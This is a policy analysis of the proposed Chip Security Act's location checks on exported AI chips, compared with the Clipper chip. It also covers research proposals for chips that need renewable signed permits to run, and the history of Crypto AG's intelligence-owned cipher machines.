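Supporters of the Chip Security Act reject the comparison with Clipper, and they are right about what the government would receive. A location check gives officials a signature and a distance, whereas Clipper gave them the means to read private conversations. The chip's secret key never has to leave the chip, so a properly built location check could not cause most of the damage that a failure of Clipper's key escrow could have caused.

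Other parts of the comparison are harder to dismiss. Clipper's access mechanism failed against the people it was meant to catch, and location checks could fail in the same way because of decoys and copied keys. The government also kept Clipper's algorithm secret, so few outsiders could examine the system before it went on sale. The June text requires Commerce to consult the public on the new mechanisms but does not require it to publish how they work. Clipper was also less coercive in one respect, because buyers could choose another telephone, while the Act would cover every advanced data-centre chip that an American company sells abroad.

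The comparison with Clipper would be much closer if Commerce later required remote shutdown. A signing key that could disable thousands of chips would be a central secret, like Clipper's escrowed keys, and its theft would be more disruptive.

### Lost sales and Chinese alternatives

Clipper's commercial failure should worry chip makers more than the rest of its history. Opponents of the Act fear that foreign buyers will avoid chips that report to Washington and turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. This would cost American companies revenue and defeat the purpose of the checks, since BIS has no authority over chips made in China.

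This risk is weakest in China, where other restrictions already limit American sales far more than a location check would. Beijing rations the H200, and the AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the defence package, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

The risk is greater in countries that can buy from both sides, such as the Gulf states and much of Southeast Asia. A telephone buyer in 1993 could give up Clipper and lose almost nothing, but a cloud company that gave up Nvidia in 2026 would lose performance and have to rewrite software built on CUDA. Most such buyers will probably put up with a location check for the next few years. They may also begin to prepare for a time when they have a choice, and the lost sales would not show up in Nvidia's accounts until much later.

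A recent decision by Nvidia is some evidence against the objection. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the company will require "neoclouds" (firms that mainly rent out AI chips) based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced as an optional service. The software will verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS. Nvidia announced the rule days before its chief executive testified to the Senate and may have adopted it to avoid something worse. Even so, it would be unlikely to impose a condition that it expected to drive many of these customers to Huawei.

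Under the June text, Commerce must compare American and foreign chips every year, and it may waive the Act's requirements if the objection proves correct. To do so, it would have to find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that all its other export powers have failed to deal with the foreign competition. It would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before the waiver. Customers might sign contracts with other suppliers before the department could prove all this.

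The July 2025 draft was more aggressive toward foreign competition, allowing a waiver only after Commerce had tried a Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The June text drops this condition, though Commerce keeps its general power to issue such rules.

### Surveillance of foreign customers

The Act applies to customers in allied countries as well as in places known for smuggling. If a German hospital bought a covered server, Commerce could record where the server was and who was using it, even if the hospital had done nothing suspicious. An American hospital with the same server would face no such requirement. Foreign critics object partly to this difference, and the usual reply, that the checks are meant to prevent diversion, does not resolve that objection.

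A better reply is that a chip's location reveals little. A ping does not show what the chip is computing, and a big data centre is hard to hide anyway. The end-user field in the register is more sensitive. For a cloud provider, the end user might be only the company that operates the servers, but if Commerce also counted the provider's customers, the register would show who was renting computing power and from whom. BIS already needs some of that information to enforce its November rule on remote access, so it would have a reason to choose the broader meaning.

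The May 2025 bill went further towards real surveillance. It would have required Commerce to study "workload verification methods", meaning ways to check what kind of computation a chip is running. A government that could do this would know whether a foreign laboratory was training a large model, and perhaps how large. The June text omits the phrase but still lets Commerce examine "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. Commerce could therefore still study workload verification, but Congress would no longer require it to.

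The June text also makes some allowance for foreign privacy law. When Commerce proposes its regulations, it must clarify how they would work in countries that restrict data exports, and offer flexibility where necessary. European officials could use this provision to insist that location records stay in Europe and that BIS receive only the failed checks. The requirement to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks applies only to the later enhancements, not to the first round of checks.

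A foreign customer would have little recourse if the department asked for too much. The June text carries over an exemption in export-control law from most of the rules under which American courts usually review agencies' decisions. The chip maker could object on its customer's behalf, but it needs BIS's goodwill for its next licence.

### Whether the checks are feasible and strict enough

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's lobby group, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that when technical safeguards came up in private, the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.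 Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview.

Foster's account relies on his memory of private conversations, and he helped introduce the bill and wants it to pass. Nvidia's silence does not confirm his account. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that the account goes further than anything the company has admitted in public. But it is easy to believe, because Nvidia would hardly have required some foreign customers to use Fleet Intelligence if it thought location checks were impossible.

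The two sides may also mean different things by "feasible". Nvidia can make an honest customer's chip report its location, but nobody has yet shown that a fleet of chips can do so reliably when smugglers are trying to defeat the location checks. It is therefore fair to call the checks untested as a defence against smugglers, but hard to argue that the basic technology is infeasible.

Little of this objection applies to the later texts. Commerce may require only techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, and under the June text its recommendations must also be cost-effective. The Act does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware. If pings did not work in some country, Commerce could send auditors instead. The association's objection would have been stronger against the May 2025 bill, which gave the industry 180 days to fit each chip with a location check and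 offered no clear alternative.

This flexibility has led to the opposite complaint, that the Act demands too little. Rehman, who has no legal training but quotes the provisions in full, objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits. A smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can borrow or fake the missing servers, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. Commerce could still order surprise inspections under this wording, but it would not have to. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long for a technology changing as quickly as AI, and suspects that industry lobbying lengthened them.

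This criticism is persuasive. A cautious or short-staffed Commerce Department could comply with the June text by collecting signed statements from large American cloud companies and scheduled audits from everyone else. Both foreign customers and smugglers would then have little to fear from the Act.

### From locating chips to disabling them

Many critics see the location check as a first step. They argue that once every exported chip has to respond to a server, a future government will want chips that fail the check to stop working. The first version of the Act, from May 2025, almost completely justified this fear. It required Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy took this to mean either slowing a chip down or giving it a kill switch, which is the natural reading. If Commerce found such a method appropriate,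 the bill obliged it to require the method on exported chips within two years, without another vote in Congress.

The sponsors scaled the bill back within weeks. The July 2025 draft added a rule of interpretation, which the June 2026 text keeps with small changes. Under this rule, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means making a chip work only inside a permitted area. The June 2026 text also no longer orders a study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips, and it uses "may" in place of "shall".

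The protection depends on the verb "direct". A law may permit something without directing an official to do it, and nothing in the June text forbids Commerce to require a kill switch. Three other provisions could allow one. Commerce must study possible enhancements within two years and then every year for three more, including "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. It may require the enhancements it chooses, or "additional mechanisms", up to two years after each study. If the Act became law in December 2026, this power would last until late 2033. The Act also does not limit Commerce's other powers under export-control law, which already let BIS attach conditions to licences.

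A defender of the Act could answer that the enhancements are supposed to improve mechanisms for detecting diversion, and that a kill switch doesn't detect diversion. This argument is reasonable, but the clause on kill switches weakens it by treating a kill switch as one kind of "chip security mechanism". The drafting history is more reassuring, because Congress considered a version with wording that pointed towards disabling chips and then removed that wording. Any official who wanted to revive the idea would have to explain why, but might face only political resistance because court review is limited.

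The Act's text is cautious, but in May 2025 Foster, one of its sponsors, wanted chips without a valid licence to be unable to start. O'Gara and colleagues have also suggested that location reports could help governments deactivate diverted chips. People who support the Act because it could lead to disabling chips will probably still want that once location checks are running. If smugglers learn to ignore the checks, the case for a penalty enforced by the chip itself will look stronger.

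Location checks would also remove part of the technical obstacle to disabling chips remotely. A chip that answers pings has a protected key, firmware that takes part in the check and a network path to a trusted server. Making the chip stop working after a failed check would still require new firmware, which an owner who distrusts the update can now decline to install. Under the Act, declining might no longer be a real choice, because if the location check needed current firmware, an owner who refused an update would eventually fail the check, and the chip maker might have to report the failure to BIS.

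Congress could settle most of this dispute by adding one sentence to the bill that bars Commerce from requiring any function that disables or slows a chip. The location checks would remain, and anyone who wanted remote shutdown would have to go back to Congress for it.

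## Proposals for chips that need a renewed licence to run

Some researchers want AI chips to have the shutdown function that the Chip Security Act neither requires nor forbids. Under on-chip licensing, a chip runs at full capacity only while it holds a valid signed permit, and each permit expires. The permit is a short digital file that the chip reads. Researchers usually call it a licence, but it is separate from the export licences that BIS grants to companies. Whoever signs the permits can stop a chip by declining to sign the next one. Nvidia's updates and telemetry give outsiders some influence as a by-product of maintenance, whereas on-chip licensing deliberately makes the buyer depend on someone else's approval for as long as the chip is in use.

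### One cycle of a permit

O'Gara and colleagues divide the design into three parts: a meter that counts the chip's work, a permit that sets how much work the chip may do, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when it reaches that limit. The meter could count hours, energy, data moved to memory, or clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's operations).

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed design. Suppose the Brazilian university buys a server with such a chip. For illustration, one unit of allowance might cover an hour at full load, and each permit might add 168 units, enough for a week.

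1. The university switches the chip on. Its allowance starts at zero, so it will not compute.
2. The chip generates a random number, which the university sends to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs the number with its private key and sends it back. The chip checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits, then adds 168 units.
4. After five days of continuous work, 48 units remain. The chip generates a new random number and the university asks for another permit. If the issuer signs, the allowance rises to 216 units.
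5. If the issuer refuses, the chip works for another 48 hours and stops.

As in attestation, the fresh random number prevents the university from reusing an old permit.

Petrie would repeat this check in thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each would control a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing, so the chip would produce faulty results if even a few stopped. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of the H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

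*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme by Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation in which a chip without a valid permit slows to 1% of its normal performance instead of shutting down. A one-hour job would then take 100 hours, which for most AI work is little different from a shutdown.

### Why the issuer needs no connection and no data

A chip's owner can easily block a remote "off" command, because they control what reaches the chip, but they cannot force the issuer to sign a new permit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore concludes that refusing to renew a permit is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely.

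Keeping a server off the internet is the most thorough defence against other kinds of remote access, but it would not remove the issuer's control here. The university could carry the random numbers and permits back and forth on a memory stick. The chip would run normally, but it would still need the issuer's signature every week.

The issuer does not need to see the university's data either. Petrie estimates that a chip's request is about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which contain nothing about the workload. The issuer would learn that someone wanted to use a chip and, from how often the requests came, roughly how hard it was working. Petrie admits that even this output may worry the operators of isolated data centres. Their concern is reasonable, because encrypted data also looks random, so a guard who inspected the file could not tell a genuine request from a leak.

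CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, stresses that such controls need neither secret monitoring nor insecure "back doors". A licence requirement that the seller discloses needs neither, but it is still a kill switch, because the chip stops running if the licence isn't renewed.

Some versions would let whoever signs a chip's firmware change what the chip does as well as disable it, because the owner could no longer decline updates. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that chips could require new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months, and stop working without it. Petrie also suggests that later permits could cover only particular model weights or approved workloads, so the issuer would decide what the university could compute.

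The issuer of permits must still decide whom to refuse, which Petrie leaves outside the design. One of the design's security features makes that decision harder. The main version stores no secret on the chip for a thief to extract, but without one the issuer cannot verify which chip generated a random number. As with Nvidia's monitoring service, a buyer could sell some chips to a smuggler and keep forwarding their messages, so the issuer would still need location checks or inspections. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts on-chip features third in a plan for an international chip agreement, after a chip registry and random audits.

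### From policy paper to circuit diagram

In January 2024, CNAS published a proposal by Aarne, Fist and Withers to put a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware and permit were up to date. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the permit, much as a software company renews a product key. The three wanted Washington to give chip makers that built the module better access to export markets, and they hoped that control over individual chips would replace some of the blanket restrictions on whole countries. This was probably the report that Yuyuan Tantian, the Chinese state-linked account, later cited in its case against the H20.

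In an earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) argued that a firmware update could add licensing to existing chips within a year if the chips could verify their firmware, refuse older versions and store data securely when switched off. An attacker might need to defeat only one component under that approach, and the later design with thousands of blocks is meant to address this weakness.

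Licensing became one part of a broader idea, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) listed several rules that a chip might enforce, including one requiring a valid permit for computations of a certain size. The full proposal followed in three parts, dated April 2025. It adds a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world and monitors all data passing between them. A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips and erases their secret keys if anyone tries to open it. The guarantee processor could prove facts about the owner's work, such as the size of a training run, without revealing the details, and it could also enforce rules, including a permit requirement. These two functions are separable, and a flexHEG that only proves facts at the owner's request gives a foreign government much less power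 than one that needs a permit to run.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national strategy by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, also proposes chips that shut down or limit themselves in unauthorised places. These would supplement export controls.

Companies already sell many of the components. Personal computers commonly will not start with unsigned firmware. Intel On Demand is a commercial version of the permit, requiring customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of Intel's chips. Nvidia's H100 has counters that track its operations, memory use and power draw. But Ansari points out that Nvidia designed those counters for debugging and that firmware can access them, so a determined owner could probably falsify their readings.

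No one has built the complete system. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware by how close they were to use. Ansari classed off-switches, on-chip meters and flexHEGs as plausible ideas without working prototypes, and rated permits that need several governments' approval lower still, as "speculative". CNAS had estimated that chip makers would need between 18 months and four years to develop the hardware, and Ansari adds about four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Scher and Thiergart (2024) were more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They thought engineers could design and test one kind of flexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

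### What would make a licensed chip acceptable abroad

Supporters know that few countries would willingly buy chips that Washington alone could disable, so they have proposed open designs, joint inspection and shared control of the licences.

An open design would let Brazilian engineers read the guarantee processor's specifications and code and confirm that it only checks permits, which is far more than Nvidia's closed firmware allows. Openness is still a limited defence against hidden functions. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall the suspicion that the NSA planted subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards. They suggest that rival countries design the critical parts together and make each other justify every choice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the processor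 and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties can design and make them. None of these measures affects the issuer's power, because even a fully transparent chip stops when its permit runs out.

Joint inspection is meant to detect whether the factory makes something other than the published design. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives of each bloc in the factories and taking perhaps one finished device in 1,000 for detailed testing and imaging. Inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one altered device if there were 1,000 of them, and about a 10% chance if there were 100. They also propose assigning devices to customers at random, so that a saboteur could not direct the altered ones to a chosen country. Inspectors could check that each chip contained the agreed public keys and no others. The buyer would then know who could sign permits, but the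 signers could still refuse to do so.

Under another proposal, two rival blocs would each make a guarantee processor, and every output would pass through both. If the outputs differ, the device locks. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules. However, a hidden flaw in either processor could cause a mismatch and stop the chip, so this design may do more to protect the rules than to protect the owner from a shutdown.

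Only shared control of the permits changes who can stop a chip, and the effect depends on how many signatures a permit needs. The table assumes that five governments, including the United States, each hold a key.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop a chip | What happens to American power |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | Five | Washington cannot stop a chip alone |
| Any three | Three | Washington needs two other governments to refuse with it |
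| All five | One | Washington can still stop any chip alone, and so can the other four |

If a chip's permit needs signatures from five governments, any one of them can stop the chip by refusing to sign, so the buyer has five governments to fear instead of one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* presents permits signed by all or a majority of governments as a way to ensure international accountability, and Ansari suggests that such approval could reduce any one party's control over shutdown. That would be right if governments had to agree before switching a chip off, but with permits they have to agree before it can stay on. Aarne and Petrie describe the opposite arrangement, in which a signature from any one of several major states is enough, so all of them must refuse before a chip stops.

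If Brazil held one of those keys, it could license its own chips whatever Washington did, and the United States would lose its power over them. But China could use a key to license any chip smuggled into the country, and the scheme would no longer enforce export controls. The United States would therefore probably accept only trusted allies as key holders. A buyer outside that group would be safer in a dispute with Washington alone, but not if the key holders imposed sanctions together. Majority rule would reduce this problem but not remove it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto over new rules, and suggest that smaller states might share a single vote.

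They also discuss a version in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI hardware. Its attraction is that countries falling behind in AI could press the leaders to slow down or share their technology. The great powers would then have control over each other's hardware, but a country without a key would have no such leverage.

A guaranteed minimum of use without a licence would remove part of the issuer's power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* compares such a minimum to a "bill of rights". Small clusters, or AI models that governments had once approved as safe, could run indefinitely without a licence. A hospital using an approved model could then keep running it even if the issuer refused a renewal. Aarne and Petrie consider this too difficult for early versions. Nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction to the minimum rules, so any loophole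 in them would be permanent.

### Lost keys, crises and power cuts

If every chip depends on one private key, a thief who copied the key could sign unlimited permits and free every chip from the restriction. The thief could not stop anyone's chips, because a chip stops only when it doesn't get a new signed permit. An attacker who destroyed all copies of the key would do more harm to owners, since every chip would stop permanently once its allowance ran out.

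Petrie proposes encrypted backups in several countries or regions, specialised hardware to guard the keys, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several parties must cooperate to sign. Some of these remedies work against each other. Each backup is another copy that could be stolen, and requiring more signatures makes theft harder but also makes it easier for one party to block permits. Separate keys for each batch are the most convincing remedy, because they limit the damage from both theft and loss.

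Coercion is a more serious objection, because it would use the scheme as designed. In a dispute with Brazil, the United States could stop signing Brazil's permits, and if permits were weekly, most of Brazil's licensed chips would stop within days. The US government would not have to hack anything or send a command, and hinting that it might withhold permits might be enough. The section on Starlink terminals in Ukraine covers a vendor that has switched devices off. Ansari considers the main objection to remote shutdown political, because the ability to shut chips down creates leverage that "many states will find unacceptable".

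Aarne and Petrie answer that governments could promise to use the system only against genuine threats to international security, and could write that promise into their laws or constitutions. The promise would be weak protection in a crisis, because that is when a government is most likely to see a genuine threat. Year-long permits would give Brazil time to find other hardware, but would also let a smuggler use the chips unchecked for a year.

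The case for licensing is stronger when the alternative is no chip. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that manufacturers might be able to sell licensed chips to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. Those customers may reasonably prefer a chip that Washington can stop from running to no chip, but customers who can already buy unrestricted chips gain nothing from the change.

Chips could also stop when the issuer wanted them to keep running. Petrie acknowledges that a flaw in the security blocks could halt legitimate work. Power cuts are a less obvious danger, because in Petrie's design the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. A hospital's AI server would need a new permit after every blackout, possibly while the network was still down, and so would the chips of a grid operator that used AI to help restore the supply. A chip that stored its allowance in protected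 memory could restart by itself, but an attacker could then try to tamper with the stored number.

Petrie proposes permits that last for days and emergency delivery by satellite link or on physical storage devices. These would help during an ordinary network failure, though long permits would not help a chip that had just lost its allowance. Licensing would apply mainly to data-centre AI chips, and the basic control systems of hospitals and power grids generally run on other processors. The risk would grow as such institutions came to rely on AI services. A backup in a second data centre is a sensible precaution, but it would also stop if the issuer's service failed.

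American policymakers have recently proposed emergency shutdowns of AI systems. In *AI Kill Switches* (CSET, November 2026), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji write that an intervention can be as narrow as one chip or as broad as a whole data centre, and that broader ones cause more collateral damage. On-chip licensing can be very precise if the issuer knows which chip it is refusing. But an issuer that knows only that some of a country's chips are missing may have to choose between refusing everyone a licence and doing nothing.

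### Owners who break the lock

Like a location check, a permit scheme has to withstand an owner who can work on the chip in a laboratory for months. Petrie's thousands of blocks are meant to make such an attack uneconomic, because the owner would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. The common tools for editing circuits are too coarse for the smallest features on modern AI chips. Petrie designed mainly against a secret private project with about $1 billion to spend and more than 10,000 chips to unlock, and treats resisting a national government as a harder, more ambitious goal. A logical flaw shared by all the blocks would undo much of this protection, so Petrie recommends using several independent block designs on each chip.

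CNAS and Ansari accept a lower standard, in which tampering leaves visible traces that inspectors check for in person. This is easier to build, but it requires visits to the buildings that a smuggler would try to hide. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects firmware controls to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, but not to offer perfect security.

If the locks are imperfect, a government with a good enough laboratory might remove them from its own chips, while a hospital or university would remain dependent on the issuer. Aarne and Petrie consider a case where that government also holds a signing key for the firmware updates that a flexHEG needs. It could refuse to sign updates for everyone else, and their chips would lock while its own kept running. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of the key holders, or even one other government, extend the life of the existing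 firmware. But if a single signature is enough, a government could secretly extend old, looser rules for its own data centres after agreeing to stricter ones. If an extension needs a majority and only three governments hold keys, two of them could make demands of the third.

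## Crypto AG: cipher machines from a company secretly owned by intelligence agencies

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold governments cipher machines for encrypting diplomatic and military messages. From 1970 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company. They supplied many customers with weakened ciphers and read their messages. This is the best-documented case of states using a vendor to spy on its foreign customers. The buyer of a chip that needs permits, by contrast, would know who could stop it.

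The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF, working with Swiss television, revealed the ownership in February 2020. They had obtained a secret CIA history of almost 100 pages and related BND papers. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the fullest public account, draws on the same documents, and its authors advised the journalists on technical matters. The agencies wrote these histories for internal use, so they had little reason to invent the operation but some reason to exaggerate its success.

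### From a private understanding to a secret purchase

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, opened Crypto AG in Switzerland in 1952. He had made a fortune in the Second World War from a portable cipher machine that became standard in the US Army. After the war, American codebreakers could read most countries' secret messages, largely because those countries used Hagelin's older machines. His new model, the CX-52, could have ended this access. The operator set a letter on a dial, pulled a lever and read off the encrypted letter, while six wheels controlled the encryption, according to the Swiss National Museum's *The CX-52 cipher machine and an espionage scandal* (2020).

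William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker, proposed that his friend Hagelin sell his strongest machines only to countries Washington approved of. They never put this understanding in writing, and it is uncertain when it began. Press reports date it to a 1951 meeting in Washington, while the National Security Archive (2020), a research institute that has published some of Friedman's papers, describes a proposal that Hagelin accepted in 1955. In a 1957 memorandum, Friedman described a new line of machines with different levels of security. "West-oriented countries" would get the best encryption, friendly neutral countries something weaker, and countries such as Indonesia, India and Egypt the weakest. Secret marks on the instructions would distinguish the levels. The US government has released these papers, so this part of the account does not depend on the leaked histories.

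In 1960 the CIA turned the understanding with Hagelin into a written contract. The agency paid him $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant, and he agreed not to sell certain machines to listed countries. By 1965 the NSA was designing ciphers for Crypto AG's machines. Until then the Americans had mostly kept strong machines away from some countries, but now they could also supply those countries with weak ones.

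French and West German officials offered to buy the company in 1967, and Hagelin told the CIA. The Americans eventually agreed to join the Germans if the French were left out. In June 1970 the CIA and BND bought Crypto AG for 25 million Swiss francs, about $7 million, and each paid half. They owned it through a Liechtenstein entity with bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates, so no public register named them. The German company Siemens provided technical advisers and agreed to pose as the owner if anyone asked too many questions.

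### How a weakened cipher works

A cipher machine of this kind turns a short secret key into a long stream of numbers that looks random. The sender adds the stream to the message, one symbol at a time. The receiver, who has the same key, produces the same stream and subtracts it. An eavesdropper intercepts only the sums, which are useless unless the eavesdropper can predict the stream without the key.

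One way to weaken the cipher is to make the stream repeat too soon. Suppose the machine uses the same stretch of stream, K, to encrypt two passages, M₁ and M₂. The eavesdropper receives C₁ = M₁ + K and C₂ = M₂ + K, and subtracts one from the other:

C₁ − C₂ = M₁ − M₂

The secret stream has cancelled out, leaving the difference between two passages of ordinary language, which a skilled codebreaker can often separate. Some settings of the CX-52 produced a short cycle like this. In 1965 Peter Jenks of the NSA designed a version with a longer cycle, but its wheels moved in a pattern that he could predict. Crypto AG advertised this version as more secure, and customers ordered it in large numbers.

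Electronic machines allowed subtler weaknesses. For example, a machine with an 80-bit key has about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible keys, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 38 million years to test them all. If the designer builds in a hidden regularity that lets an insider rule out all but 2⁴⁰ keys, the same computer finishes in 18 minutes. The customer still chooses from all 80-bit keys, and the encrypted messages still look random.

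According to Crypto Museum, the owners still had to break the ciphers of most of Crypto AG's weakened machines, but could do so with the computing power available to them. One voice encryptor was cruder and hid its key in the signal at the start of each transmission. The NSA and CIA also agreed in 1963 to rewrite the instruction manuals so that some customers would use secure machines in insecure ways.

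The agencies intercepted customers' radio messages and decrypted them at home, without any connection to the machines. A customer who searched a machine for a hidden transmitter would have found nothing. Keeping the machine off outside networks would not have helped either, because the encrypted messages still had to be sent. But the agencies could read only what they could intercept. When Switzerland's own intelligence service later learned how to break the weak ciphers, it still needed radio and satellite listening stations to intercept the messages.

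### What the owners read

The Washington Post reported that more than 120 countries had bought the machines. Crypto Museum lists 62 countries and the United Nations as targets named in the leaked documents. The list includes NATO members such as Italy, Spain, Greece and Türkiye. The BND objected to selling weakened machines to allies, while the NSA wanted nearly everyone to have them.

By about 1980 the NSA was reading 96% of the messages it intercepted from the electronic machines whose ciphers the two countries had influenced. For new machines from Gretag, a Swiss competitor outside their control, the figure was about 7%. The gap suggests that the NSA's success came mostly from the weakened designs, not from general codebreaking skill. However, these percentages come from the leaked histories, and no outsider can check them.

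The same is true of the most striking examples. In 1988 the Americans decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, which the CIA put at 80–90% of Iran's traffic. When the United States invaded Panama in 1989, decrypted messages revealed that its ruler, Manuel Noriega, was hiding in the Vatican's embassy. There is separate evidence for a Swiss example. Swissinfo reported that Philippe Bauer, a member of the parliamentary committee that investigated the case, said the decrypted messages had helped Switzerland in a hostage affair in Libya.

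### Why customers kept buying

Several customers and one of the company's own engineers discovered weaknesses in the machines. Italy and Egypt had found the weakness in one electronic machine by 1976. In February 1979 Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who was not in on the secret, worked out that anyone who knew 100 characters of a message could break the company's main product line, the HC-500. The Argentine navy discovered the flaw that June and summoned the company's chief executive to Buenos Aires.

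The executive offered a repair that the NSA had designed. It closed the hole that Argentina had found but left the NSA a more laborious way to break the cipher. Only the vendor's hidden owners fully understood the new version. On one portable model, an engineer had to solder three memory chips onto the circuit board, an early, manual equivalent of a firmware update.

After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina learned that its enemies had read its communications. Crypto AG's mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, who secretly worked with the agencies, flew to Buenos Aires. He said that codebreakers had defeated only the old analogue voice scramblers and that the digital machines were safe. The Argentines believed him and kept buying. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA had refused to help Britain during the war, and the British learned how to break the ciphers from the Dutch navy.

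Changing suppliers protected customers less than it seemed to. The leaked documents name 14 other companies under the influence of Western agencies, including Philips and Siemens. Egypt eventually switched to an Austrian company that the BND controlled at the time, though nobody outside the agencies knows how many of its machines were affected. Gretag would have been a real alternative, but the agencies fought it by cutting Crypto AG's prices and smearing Gretag's products.

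Switzerland's neutrality also reassured buyers. So did the company's staff, most of whom could honestly deny the rumours because they did not know who owned it. But some of them caused the owners trouble by doing their jobs well. Mengia Caflisch, an engineer hired in 1978, designed a cipher that the NSA could not break, and the company built 50 machines with it before the agency could substitute a weaker cipher. The NSA allowed the sale of those machines because the buyers were banks.

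### An arrest in Iran and the Swiss inquiries

Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's best salesmen, flew to Tehran in March 1992. Iran arrested him for spying and bribery and held him for nine months. The BND secretly paid his $1 million bail after the White House refused to let the CIA contribute half. Bühler came home in January 1993, lost his job within months and began telling journalists that German and American intelligence had tampered with the company's machines.

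Iran probably had not discovered the secret when it arrested Bühler. It did not mention weakened machines in its charges, and the CIA later concluded that Iran had wanted someone to exchange for an Iranian held in Switzerland. Bühler's anger afterwards nearly exposed the secret.

The Swiss federal police had already missed one chance to uncover the operation. In 1977 the company's former head of research told them that German and American agencies owned the company and were having flaws put into exported machines, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. Army specialists wanted to test an exported machine but did not obtain one until 1982. A year later they concluded that they could neither prove nor conclusively disprove the allegation. The machine's circuits did not match the user manual, which was suspicious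 but did not prove intent.

A second investigation followed Bühler's accusations. In 1994 the police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company, but only two could describe any tampering. The police traced the company's ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital, and they closed the case in May 1995. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that American and German agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines, but it told the police that it had no sign of foreign intelligence agencies behind the company.

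The affair helped end the German partnership. The BND was also short of money and uncomfortable about spying on European allies. In June 1994 it handed over its shares, and the CIA became the sole owner. By then encryption was moving into ordinary software and Crypto AG's profits had fallen. The CIA sold off the company's assets in 2018, according to The Daily Beast. A Swedish entrepreneur bought the international business, possibly without knowing its history, and had to lay off nearly all of its 85 employees in 2020 after Switzerland suspended its export licences.

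The parliamentary committee's report is the strongest check on the leaked documents. The committee obtained the CIA history and had no doubt that it was genuine, but found it often imprecise about Switzerland and sometimes plainly wrong. The committee also had the Swiss service's own files, found in a former command bunker. Those files confirm the foreign ownership, the export of weak machines and the use of the decrypted messages, but only from 1993 onward. The evidence for the price and terms of the 1970 purchase, the share of messages that the NSA could read and most of the conversations with suspicious customers still comes from the leaked histories and from people who took part.

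The committee also found that Swiss intelligence later obtained details of the weak ciphers with American consent, without telling the defence ministers of the time. It concluded that Switzerland shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did.

### Whether a modern vendor could do the same

Crypto AG's owners, the CIA and BND, could read customers' encrypted messages. They could not switch a machine off, and could change one only when its user accepted a repair or replacement. Because they owned the company, they could direct it without a surveillance law or an export licence. They used this power against customers for decades.

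The agencies that owned Crypto AG could not keep their access to themselves. Sweden, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Israel and Britain all learned to break some of the company's ciphers, and Yugoslavia worked out how to break one of the machines it had bought. This supports Nvidia's argument against built-in access better than the Clipper chip does.

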